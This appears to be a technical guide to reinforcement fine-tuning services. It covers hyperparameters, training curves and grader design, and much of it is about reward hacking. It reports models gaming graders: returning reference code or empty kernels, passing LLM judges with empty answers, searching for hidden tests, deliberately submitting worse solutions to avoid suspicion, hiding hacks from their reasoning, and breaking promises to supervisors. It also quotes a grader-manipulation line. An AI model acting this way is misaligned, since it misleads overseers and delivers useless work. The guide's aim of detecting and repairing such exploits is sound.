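AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* reports that small datasets often keep improving for 6 to 12 passes, while larger ones may do best with 3 to 6. It recommends a batch size of 128 for most uses. At that size, the insurer would get fewer than two updates per pass from its 200 training claims, so it would need a smaller batch or many more passes.

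Reasoning effort can be low, medium or high, and the default is medium. Microsoft suggests raising it if the model performs poorly. A higher setting will probably make each answer slower and more expensive.

The compute multiplier is harder to interpret because the two companies describe it differently. Microsoft's guide says that a higher value produces more answers per prompt, while OpenAI's billing guide says it encourages longer reasoning. A customer can test which is right by running a few steps at 1 and a few at 2. Dividing the total reasoning tokens by the average per answer gives the number of answers. If that number doubles, Microsoft's description is right, and if the average length rises instead, OpenAI's is.

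The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, doesn't transfer well between services. AWS recommends 0.0001 for Bedrock, but the sample request in its *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* uses 0.00001. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* gives a default of 0.00004 for multi-turn training, and its *Monitoring RFT training* recommends 0.0000001 for Nova models on SageMaker. A customer who moves to another service should start with the new service's default and lower the rate if the reward swings widely or collapses.

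### One step from a real job

OpenAI's published log entry covers step 10 of a 20-step job that used GPT-4o as a model grader. These are its main figures:

| Measurement | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average reward | 0.422 | 0.675 |
| Average reward reported for the grader | 0.447 | 0.675 |
| Total reasoning tokens | 1,668,339 | 38,978 |
| Average reasoning tokens per answer | 3,330 | 1,949 |
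| Tokens the grader read per answer | 241 | 241 |
| Tokens the grader wrote per answer | 139 | 141 |
| Average time per grader call | 2.7 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Grader errors | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the total reasoning tokens by the averages gives 501 training answers and 20 validation answers. The grader's token counts give the same numbers.

The log has two averages for the training reward. The 501 graded answers earned 224 points, or 0.447 each. The overall average, 0.422, would fit 215 points across 510 answers, as if nine more answers had gone ungraded and scored −1 each. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the average answer length in the same entry also fits 510 answers. If this reading is right, nine technical failures lowered the reported reward from 0.447 to 0.422.

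The step took 731 seconds. Sampling and updating the weights took most of that time. Validation took 102 seconds, or 14%, for only 20 answers. Validating at all 20 steps would take about 34 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes at every fifth step. Computing the 501 training grades one at a time would have taken 22 minutes, so the service must have run many grader calls at once.

The validation score is much higher than the training score, although AWS's *Evaluate your RFT model* describes the opposite as normal. The validation cases were probably easier, since the model used 41% fewer reasoning tokens on them, so the gap at a single step is a poor measure of how well training is going. Comparing each curve with its own starting point is more useful, though the training curve will still fluctuate because each step uses different prompts.

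### How noisy the validation score is

The standard error measures how much an average tends to vary by chance. For n independent pass-or-fail answers with an average of p, it is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.675 \times 0.325}{20}} \approx 0.105$$

A 95% range for the model's true score therefore runs from about 0.47 to 0.88. The validation answers in OpenAI's log earned a total of 13.5 points, so at least one must have received partial credit. Partial credit can only reduce the variation for a given average, so the standard error is at most 0.105 if the answers are independent.

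If the validation score rose from 0.675 to 0.725 at the next check, the difference could come from one more correct answer out of 20. If the two checks used independent sets of 20 answers, the score would have to change by about 0.29 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real threshold is somewhat lower because each check repeats the same cases. The next table shows how the margin shrinks with more cases.

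| Validation cases, one answer each | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.105 | ±0.21 |
| 100 | 0.047 | ±0.09 |
| 200 | 0.033 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | ±0.03 |

Sampling several answers to each case helps less than adding cases. Microsoft's older guide gives a default of five answers per case, so 20 answers might cover only four cases. More answers would measure the model's performance on those four more precisely, but wouldn't show how it handles other cases. With a small validation set, the customer can at least compare the average score of the first five checks with that of the last five, instead of reacting to each change.

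### What the curves can mean

**Training reward rises while validation reward stays flat.** AWS treats this as reward hacking, and Microsoft says a large divergence may be a sign of it. It could also mean that the model has memorized the training cases or that the validation set is too small to show a real gain. An exploit that works on every prompt would raise both rewards, since the same grader scores both sets.

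The insurer can ask its adjusters to score 50 training answers that the grader passed. If they reject many of them, the model has probably found an exploit. If they accept them, the insurer can run the base model and the latest checkpoint on 200 new claims. A higher score for the checkpoint would mean the original validation set was too noisy, while no improvement would suggest memorization.

AWS found another cause in one of its own runs. Validation reward fell while training reward stalled at about 3.7 out of 5. The team read the rollouts and found that the example in the instructions left out a field that the reference answers required and used the wrong output format. Changing the learning rate wouldn't have fixed either problem.

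**One part of a combined grader rises alone.** Suppose the label and the explanation each count for half the reward, as in OpenAI's security-policy example. If the label score stays at 0.60 while the explanation score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the overall reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 even though the decisions haven't improved. OpenAI plots each grader separately, so this is easy to spot.

Experts can then compare explanations from before and after training without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new ones, the gain is real but limited to the explanations. If they don't, the model has probably learned to produce what the grader rewards. The customer should also check whether label scores vary within each group, because training can't improve the labels if every answer in a group has the same label score.

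**Reasoning becomes much longer or shorter.** A change in length can be healthy. In AWS's run on school-level mathematics problems, responses shortened from about 625 tokens to 400 while training reward rose from roughly 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. A sudden jump is more worrying because the model may be stuck in a loop or the grader may give long answers higher scores. A sudden, large drop may mean the model has started guessing.

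The customer can compare expert scores for the longest and shortest answers, then count how many answers reached the token limit. AWS recommends raising the limit if more than 5% do, because training otherwise discourages attempts that might have succeeded with more tokens. On Bedrock, the customer can also check entropy, which measures how varied the model's token choices are. A sharp fall to near zero usually means the model is repeating one kind of response.

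**Parse errors fall as reward rises.** A parse error occurs when the service can't read an answer in the required format. If unreadable answers score 0, the reward rises as the model learns the format, even if it gets no better at the task. Suppose 70% of the insurer's readable answers are right, but 20% of all answers are unreadable. The average reward is 0.56, and it will rise to 0.70 once every answer is readable. Dividing the reward by the share of readable answers gives the accuracy of those answers, which is 0.70 both before (0.56 / 0.80) and after (0.70 / 1.00).

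OpenAI considers a few parse errors normal early in training. If there are many, the response format or the grader's field names are probably wrong. OpenAI counts crashes in the customer's Python code separately from failures of its own servers, so the customer can tell who has to fix the problem.

**If the scores within each group are the same**, the customer should first test the grader on a known good answer and a known bad one. If both get the same score, the grader is broken. If the grader works, a high average reward means the prompts are too easy, and a low one means they are too hard. On Bedrock, AWS considers an average reward that plateaus below 0.15 a warning sign.

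For SageMaker, AWS suggests reducing the group size from eight to four and adding more prompts to each batch, which it expects to reduce the number of groups whose rollouts all get the same score. For hard prompts, this can have the opposite effect. If the model passes each prompt 5% of the time, 64 groups of eight include about 22 with mixed scores and 42 with identical scores. Using the same 512 rollouts for 128 groups of four gives about 24 groups with mixed scores and 104 with identical scores. Adding easier prompts would probably help more.

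Whatever the problem, AWS advises changing one thing at a time and watching the results for 25 to 50 steps. That is longer than OpenAI's entire 20-step example, so a customer with a short job may have to rerun it to test a change.

### Choosing a checkpoint

OpenAI saves a checkpoint at every validation step but keeps only the three with the highest validation reward. If the model has found an exploit, this rule favors the checkpoints that use it most. The following scores are invented to show how a job could lose its best model:

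| Step | Grader's score | Experts' score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.61 | No |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.69 | No |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.50 | Yes |

The experts rate the model from step 8 best, but OpenAI would delete it. The customer could avoid this by pausing at step 8 and having experts score some answers before resuming. Bedrock's early stopping, which is on by default, has a similar weakness. It ends training when the validation metrics stop improving, so it may let a run continue as long as an exploit keeps raising the score.

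The highest score among several checkpoints is also likely to be partly luck. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 67.5% and each gave 20 independent answers graded pass or fail, the best would score about 86% on average. A customer who reported that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by about 18 points.

The insurer therefore needs test claims that it has not used for training or validation. It could use 100 of its 200 test claims to choose a checkpoint and the other 100 to compare that checkpoint with the base model. Adjusters should decide whether each answer is right without knowing which model wrote it. If two checkpoints score within a few points of each other, the earlier one is probably safer because it has had less time to learn an exploit.

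A provider's evaluation tool may not be independent enough to detect a lenient grader. SageMaker's evaluation jobs use the customer's own reward function by default, so they can show whether the model does well on new prompts, but any leniency in the grader carries over. In one AWS run, the reward function accepted an output format that the external benchmark didn't. The model learned that format, and its reward rose while its benchmark score fell. AWS recommends scoring the same rollouts with a stricter, separate program.

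### What each service lets the customer see and set

| Service | Settings beyond passes, batch size and learning rate | Measurements | Checkpoints and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute multiplier, reasoning effort, validation frequency and samples | Reward for each grader, errors, reasoning tokens, timing | Best three by validation reward; pause at any time |
| Microsoft Foundry | Same as OpenAI | Reward, reasoning tokens, results of each validation run | Automatic checkpoints; pause after the first step |
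| Amazon Bedrock | Answers per prompt, response length, reasoning effort, validation frequency | Average, highest and lowest reward; length; entropy; unfinished answers | Early stopping by default |
| SageMaker, multi-turn | Algorithm, group size, temperature, limits on updates and outdated rollouts | Full rollouts, groups without spread, turns, pass@k | AWS manages checkpoints |
| Tinker | Any part of the training program | Metrics for each step, a record of each evaluation rollout | Log of all saved checkpoints |

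OpenAI and Microsoft give customers enough measurements to notice most of the patterns above, but don't let them change the algorithm in response. OpenAI also showed individual validation answers in its Evals platform, which is due to close on November 30. Bedrock shows validation curves only to customers who upload a validation set. According to AWS's guide, the Nova service on SageMaker didn't support validation during training, so customers had to run separate evaluation jobs.

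SageMaker's multi-turn service can measure reliability as well as average reward, but not with its default settings. AWS's *Model evaluation* lists a default of one attempt per prompt at a temperature of 0, which makes the model's choices as predictable as possible. To measure how often the model succeeds at least once in eight attempts, the customer must request at least eight attempts per prompt and raise the temperature.

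Fireworks AI's job is more configurable than a fixed job but less so than a programmable one. Customers can set the temperature, the token limit and the number of answers per prompt, which defaults to four and can range from two to eight.

Thinking Machines' Tinker gives the customer the most control. *Tutorial 402* covers the scaling of advantages and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The example in *Your first RL run* reports correct answers and correct formatting separately, and reaches about 63% accuracy after 15 steps. Thinking Machines also logs every saved checkpoint, so a customer can choose among them using expert scores instead of the training grader's.

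## Reward hacking: how models exploit a customer's grader

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well for the wrong reason. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route that doesn't do what the grader's author wanted. It can happen whenever the reward is misspecified, meaning that its highest-scoring behavior differs from the behavior its author wanted. Hang, of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, says this happens "all the time". (A grader that openly pays for bad behavior is a different problem, because the model is then doing what its author asked.)

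### Why training finds loopholes

The scores are the training program's only information about what the customer wants. Suppose seven of eight answers to an insurance claim are honest attempts that score 0.4 each, and the eighth uses a trick that scores 1. The GRPO formula gives the trick an advantage of +2.65 and each honest answer −0.38. The model can learn such tricks without planning to cheat, because random sampling produces some odd answers and training reinforces any that score well.

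A toy model with invented numbers shows how fast a rare trick can spread. At the start, 1% of answers use an exploit that scores 1, and honest answers average 0.4. Each training step multiplies the odds of the exploit by e raised to the difference in score, or e^0.6, which is about 1.82. After n steps, the exploit's share of all answers, s, follows from:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times e^{0.6n}$$

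The last column of the table assumes that an answer using the exploit is worthless to the customer.

| Step | Answers using the exploit | Average grader score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 27% | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 55% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 93% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

After about eight steps, half of all answers use the exploit. By step 10, the average grader score has more than doubled, while the model has become almost useless.

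Making the exploit rarer at the start delays it only slightly. If it begins in 0.1% of answers instead of 1%, it reaches half of them four steps later. The average score of honest answers matters more. If that average is 0.8, the exploit has a much smaller advantage and takes about 23 steps to reach half of answers. Hard tasks are therefore more exposed, because honest attempts at them score badly.

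Real runs will be faster or slower than the toy model because the growth rate depends on the learning rate and the limits on each update, and honest answers usually improve during training too. But the OpenAI job with a published log had 20 steps, which would be plenty of time for the exploit to take over at the toy model's speed.

Training can't reinforce an exploit until the model tries it. If the model tries it in one answer out of 10,000 on average, a trial run of 2,000 rollouts has an 18% chance of including an example, while a full run of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A trial run with no exploits is therefore weak evidence that the grader is safe for a longer run.

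### Mako's GPU kernels

The best-documented customer case is that of Mako, which used about 100 prompts to train GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of machine learning on a graphics chip. Few examples exist for new chips such as NVIDIA's B200, so Mako had little for the model to imitate. But it could check whether a kernel gave the right result and time it against the same calculation in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

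Early in training, the model began to score well without writing useful kernels. Mako's staff read the rollouts by hand and found seven kinds of cheating. OpenAI's presenters name three:

- The model returned the reference code, which is correct by definition.
- It wrote a kernel that did nothing.
- It wrote an "identity" kernel, which returns its input unchanged.

The presenters don't explain how the last two passed a correctness test. The model may have used PyTorch for the calculation and added an empty kernel only so that the code would appear to use one. Zi and Hang say the model got around the test by referring to PyTorch code, which fits that explanation.

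Mako tightened a model grader's instructions so that the grader detected all seven kinds of cheating and scored them zero. It also added a program that examined each answer's syntax tree, a map of the code's structure, to confirm that the kernel existed and that the code launched it. According to AI Engineer, an answer could earn the reward for correct results and real speed only after passing these checks.

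The syntax-tree check and the model grader catch different exploits. A plain text search could match a kernel's name in a comment, while a syntax tree shows whether the code calls the kernel. But a program can pass the syntax-tree check by launching a kernel that does nothing. Catching that requires the model grader or a better correctness test.

With these protections in place, the trained model did much better than the original GPT-5. Mako then had it write three kernels for each task and kept the best, which beat the state of the art by 72%. OpenAI's presenters don't name the benchmark or the previous record holder, explain how Mako averaged the speeds, or give a result for a single attempt. Keeping the best of three is reasonable for kernels, since a customer can time all three, but it can raise a score a lot. For example, a model that beats a rival on half of its attempts will do so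 at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time.

The presenters also don't say how common the cheating was before and after the repairs, or whether an eighth kind appeared later. Mako is good evidence that reading rollouts can save a training run, but it doesn't show that its checks caught all the cheating.

### Text overlap and loose tests

As the burst-pipe example showed, a text grader such as ROUGE-1 can score a wrong answer above a right one. It can also give the highest score to an answer that makes no decision. Suppose the reference answer is "The policy covers damage from sudden leaks."

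| Answer | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The policy covers or excludes damage from sudden or gradual leaks" | None | 0.78 |
| "The policy excludes damage from gradual leaks" | Wrong | 0.71 |
| "Sudden leaks like this one are insured" | Right | 0.29 |

The first answer also scores 0.78 when the reference is "The policy excludes damage from gradual leaks." A model could therefore repeat that answer for every claim of this kind without reading the policy. Checking the decision in a separate field removes the incentive to do this.

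Rewards that measure only recall have a similar weakness because they don't penalize irrelevant results. Under Qodo's published reward, an agent that returned 50 facts, including all five relevant ones, would score 1, although its F1 score would be 0.18.

Code tests are weak when they cover too few cases. A program that gives the wrong result for 10% of inputs passes three random tests 73% of the time, but passes 50 such tests only about 0.5% of the time. If the tests are fixed and the model can see them, it can pass them all with a program that only looks up the expected results.

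An agent with a terminal may be able to find the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. In evaluations designed to reveal this behavior, the models searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of attempts. One model added unrelated text-processing code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it.

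Finished models also behave this way. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests.

In Cognition's setup, each virtual machine both ran the agent's tools and graded its final answer. This is safe only if the agent can't access the grading code or the reference answers. A customer can copy the tests onto the machine after the rollout ends, replacing any test files the agent has changed, or grade the answer on another machine.

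### Model graders that pass empty answers

Model graders can mark a response correct even when it doesn't solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers discovered this weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", in responses of fewer than 30 tokens. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it was given the reference answers.

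Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses to a range of graders, using questions from five sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. Some were phrases, and others were just a colon, a comma or a blank space. The table shows how often each grader accepted them.

| Grader | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
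| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist | 0.1% | 3% |

Newer models may be harder to fool, but OpenAI allows customers to use only nine older models as graders, including GPT-4o and o1.

An empty phrase increases a model's reward only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the model's honest attempts. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 54% of school-level mathematics questions, but a model that already solves 90% of them would receive less reward if it switched to that phrase. If the model solves only 5% of a customer's problems, even o1's average acceptance rate of 6% could make the empty phrase more rewarding than honest attempts.

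The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the weakness to graders solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. When they removed the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its acceptance rate on school-level mathematics fell from 88% to zero. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where the grader often needs the question to judge the answer.

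Asking the grader to reason before deciding didn't reliably prevent exploitation. When Zhao and colleagues combined this with a majority vote over five judgments, the average acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Customers of OpenAI's service therefore can't assume that its model grader is safe because it writes out reasoning steps. A larger grader isn't necessarily safer either. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion weights gave the best balance between resisting empty answers and agreeing with GPT-4o on real ones.

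The most effective fix was to train the grader. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it incorrect. They combined these with 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them to produce a grader called Master-RM-7B. It almost never accepted empty responses, even ones that weren't in its training data, and it matched human grades on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did. The empty responses it trained on were all openings, so a model might still find an empty ending that fools it.

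Most customers can start with a simpler check in code. The insurer's code can give a score of zero to any answer that lacks a decision or a clause number, and send only the rest to the model grader. This won't stop subtler exploits, such as the synonyms and treatment plans that o4-mini added to its medical answers, or a grader's bias toward polished writing, which skewed Cosine's early training. The survey describes attacks that put text in an answer to manipulate the grader, so the insurer's tests should include a few answers with lines like "this response deserves full marks".

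### Detecting an exploit

OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores. If the model has learned to exploit the grader, its answers will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. The customer should look for a growing gap, because a constant one may just mean that the grader is lenient. In the toy model, the gap equals the share of answers that use the exploit, so it rises from 1 point to 10 by step 4 and to 55 by step 8.

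The insurer could measure the gap between the grader's scores and its adjusters' scores on the base model, and then again every few training steps. The adjusters would score the answers without seeing the grader's scores. A random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one exploit if 10% of answers use it, but only a 26% chance if 1% do.

Reading high-scoring answers is more efficient. Suppose that 10% of answers use an exploit that always gets full marks, and that 20% of the honest answers also get full marks. About 36% of the full-mark answers then use the exploit, and a random sample of ten has almost a 99% chance of including at least one. The insurer should also read some answers just below the top. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct labels without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because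 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A second model grader would cost less than experts, but it may have the same weakness as the first. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, from different companies, each accepted the single word "Solution" for at least 69% of the questions in all five sets. Checks that don't depend on a model can give better warning, for example by flagging answers that suddenly shrink to a few words or a kernel that seems to finish faster than the chip could read its input.

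### Repairing the grader

Once the customer finds an exploit, the order of the repairs matters:

1. Pause the job, so that the exploit stops spreading.
2. Read the high-scoring rollouts, sort the exploits into kinds and save examples of each.
3. Change the task or the main score so that the exploit no longer pays.
4. Add a check that gives a score of zero to any exploits that remain.
5. Run the new grader on the saved exploits and on good honest answers.
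6. Restart from a checkpoint that predates the exploit, or from the base model.

Changing the main score is a better first step than adding a check, because a check can miss other forms of the same exploit. Suppose the model has learned to list every clause in the policy so that one of them matches the reference. The insurer could add a model grader to detect lists, but the model might then spread the clauses across several sentences. If the answer must instead contain exactly one clause number in its own field, the exploit stops working and the insurer doesn't need to detect it.

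In the toy model, an imperfect check may achieve little. Suppose nine-tenths of the exploits are obvious and the rest are disguised. A check that gives every obvious exploit a score of zero catches 90% of exploits at first. But the disguised ones still score 1, so they keep spreading at the original speed. They grow from 0.1% of answers to half in about 12 steps, only four steps later than without the check.

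In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a general argument of this kind about an agent that gains reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's average reward, training can favor it, and further training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. Baum bases this on an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, and Mako's success suggests that checks can work well enough within a single job. Still, the argument is a good reason to keep reading rollouts after a repair.

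A harsher penalty can make up for some missed exploits. If the check catches exploits at random and scores them zero, it must catch more than 60% of them for cheating to score below the honest average of 0.4. With a penalty of −1, catching more than 30% is enough. But the penalty also applies to honest answers that the check flags by mistake. If it flags 5% of them, a score of zero lowers the honest average from 0.40 to 0.38, while a penalty of −1 lowers it to 0.33. The customer can use the fifth repair step, testing on good answers, to find out whether the check flags too many of them to use the harsher penalty.

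Restarting from an early checkpoint saves time because unlearning an exploit can be slower than learning it. In the toy model, 80% of answers use the exploit by step 10. If the customer then fixes the grader to score the exploit zero and continues training the same model, honest answers outscore the exploit by only 0.4, and it takes another 15 steps to bring the exploit back down to 1% of answers. On OpenAI's service, all three saved checkpoints may have learned the exploit, so the base model could be the only starting point without it.

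### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought can reveal an exploit that isn't visible in its answer. For example, the model might write that the grader accepts any answer with a clause number in it. OpenAI's graders can't use this evidence because they receive the final text, any structured data or audio, and the tool calls, but not the reasoning. Customers can see how many reasoning tokens the model used but can't read them.

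Open-weight models can give customers more access to the model's reasoning. On Tinker, the customer's own program can save the reasoning from every rollout. An insurer could search those records for words such as "grader", "test" and "score", then read the rollouts that contain them.

A model's reasoning won't always show when it is targeting the grader. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of attempts they targeted the grader without writing about it.

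Customers who can read the model's reasoning may be tempted to make the grader penalize suspicious thoughts. Google did something like this by accident in one small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

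| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model hacked more and mentioned it less often. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the comparison involves only two runs.

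A customer can easily make the same mistake on a programmable service by sending the whole rollout to a model grader with instructions to mark down any sign of cheating. It is safer to send the grader only the answer and the record of tool calls, and to keep the reasoning in a separate log for people to read. Training still affects the reasoning through the answer's score, but the customer at least avoids rewarding the model for hiding its intentions.

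### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to cheat one grader may also misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers published a study of models that learned to reward hack in training similar to the company's own production runs. According to Højmark and colleagues, this study and another found that training on open reward hacking increased bad behavior on prompts unlike those in training. They explain that the models come to treat getting the grader's approval and doing the task as separate goals.

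One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the exploit is allowed. A model that uses the exploit is then following its instructions, so training no longer rewards it for violating them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted effects. It also doesn't improve the answers, so an insurer's model would still list every clause.

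Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured a broader tendency they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model changes its behavior according to what it thinks the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. Asking a model whether it does this doesn't work well, because it may recognize the question as a test.

They instead made two copies of the same o3 checkpoint and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though finishing the job meant using it.

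| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader "wanted" completion | Broke it when the grader "wanted" honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

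They also compared ordinary open-weight models with versions that had learned to hack rewards. When the documents reversed the grader's preference on one coding style, gpt-oss-120b changed its behavior by an average of 33 percentage points, and its hacking version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Both hacking versions showed more reward-seeking than the ordinary models, but the increase in percentage points was much larger for gpt-oss-120b.

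The o3 run was general training for a leading model, whereas a typical customer job has one task, one grader and perhaps 10,000 rollouts. Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking grows because it works across many environments. With a single grader, the model can score just as well by learning one trick. For example, they note that a model could learn to skip difficult code tests without learning to seek reward more generally.

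The starting points also differ, because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, while customers normally start from a released model that has had some. Released models also vary in how often they cheat. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

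The gpt-oss-120b result is closer to a customer's situation, since Bedrock offers the smaller gpt-oss-20B for reinforcement fine-tuning. But the hacking version was deliberately trained to cheat. A customer who notices an exploit at step 6 and restarts from a clean checkpoint has given the model much less practice at cheating. The risk of spread is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured reward-seeking before and after an ordinary hosted job. The loss from the exploit itself is much more certain, because the customer has paid for a model that does the task badly.

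## When the customer's reward conflicts with the developer's rules

Sometimes a grader has no loophole and the model learns exactly what the customer wanted, but the developer of the base model forbids or discourages that behavior. The customer may be a criminal, may have overlooked a side effect, or may have a good reason for needing something the developer's general rules exclude. A check that stops the criminal can easily also block a customer with a good reason, such as a hospital, and may not prevent the side effect.

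### Misuse, carelessness and legitimate needs

Deliberate misuse is the simplest case. A fraud gang could reward a model for writing messages that appear to come from a bank and persuade people to hand over their passwords. Stanford HAI, a research institute, has reported that a small amount of fine-tuning through a public service can weaken a model's safeguards.

Careless rewards are probably much more common than deliberately harmful ones. Suppose a travel company trains a sales assistant on simulated customers, with a reward of 1 for each sale and 0 otherwise. Honest descriptions sell to 30% of customers, while falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight sells to 45%. In a large group of replies split evenly between the two approaches, the GRPO formula gives the false claims an average advantage of about +0.15 and the honest descriptions about −0.15. Training therefore makes the false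 claims more likely, even though nobody at the company asked for them. The company could fix this by giving zero to any reply that states a false deadline.

A support grader can discourage honesty in a similar way. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, so the model learns to guess. The company can instead deduct c points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the guess is right, guessing then pays only when:

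$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a deduction of 1, answering raises the model's expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a deduction of 3, the threshold is 75%.

Legitimate needs are harder to handle with general rules. A moderation company has to train a model on the hateful posts it wants to remove. A crisis line may want a model to summarize what callers say about suicide. A security firm may reward a model for proving that a client's software has a flaw, but an attacker might use the same grader, so the provider has to know who the customer is and whether the client agreed to the test.

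### OpenAI's checks, from sign-up to deployment

OpenAI's checks are the best documented, although its service has almost closed. The first is verification, for which a business may have to supply its registration details, official documents and an account of what it does or how it intends to use OpenAI's products, according to *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may compare these with public records and screen the business for risk. A person needs a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organization. This makes it harder for someone who has lost access to come back under a new name.

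*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* found in 2025 that approval was immediate. Verification can deter a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, but it does little to stop a reputable company from submitting a careless grader.

The other checks screen the data before training and test the finished model in 13 categories. The table groups these categories by subject, and its last column gives invented examples of legitimate work that might cause a problem.

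| Subject | OpenAI's categories | Work that might cause a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | harassment/threatening, hate, hate/threatening | Moderation that quotes posts |
| Self-harm | self-harm/instructions, self-harm/intent | Summaries of crisis calls |
| Sexual content | sexual, sexual/minors | Child protection casework |
| Violence | violence | Emergency medicine, injury claims |
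| Illegal acts | illicit | Fraud investigation, security testing |
| Sensitive data | sensitive, highly-sensitive | Medical and legal records |
| Advice and ideology | advice, propaganda | Clinical advice, research on extremism |

Some of the definitions are broad. OpenAI describes the violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which could include an insurer's summary of a claim for a broken leg. A moderation company can reduce the risk by having its model return the number of the rule a post violates instead of quoting the post. This change helps with the final test but not with the data screening, because the posts are still in the prompts.

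Each category has its own pass threshold. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test cases. If a category had 100 cases and allowed five failures, a model that gives a forbidden answer 3% of the time would have about a 92% chance of passing, while one that does so 10% of the time would have about a 6% chance.

A customer whose model fails can retrain it. OpenAI suggests using its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for its models' behavior, to decide what training data to add. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer must also make sure the grader rewards the right response to the new prompts. The security firm could add requests from people who don't have permission to test a system, and have the grader give full marks for refusing them. Those requests would also have to pass the data screening.

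The checks and other setup are especially noticeable in small jobs. In the 2025 account, the smallest job that could be run had 14 training prompts and 6 validation prompts, and it took two hours instead of the expected 20 minutes.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) continue to apply after deployment, and customers who break them can lose access.

### What the checks can miss

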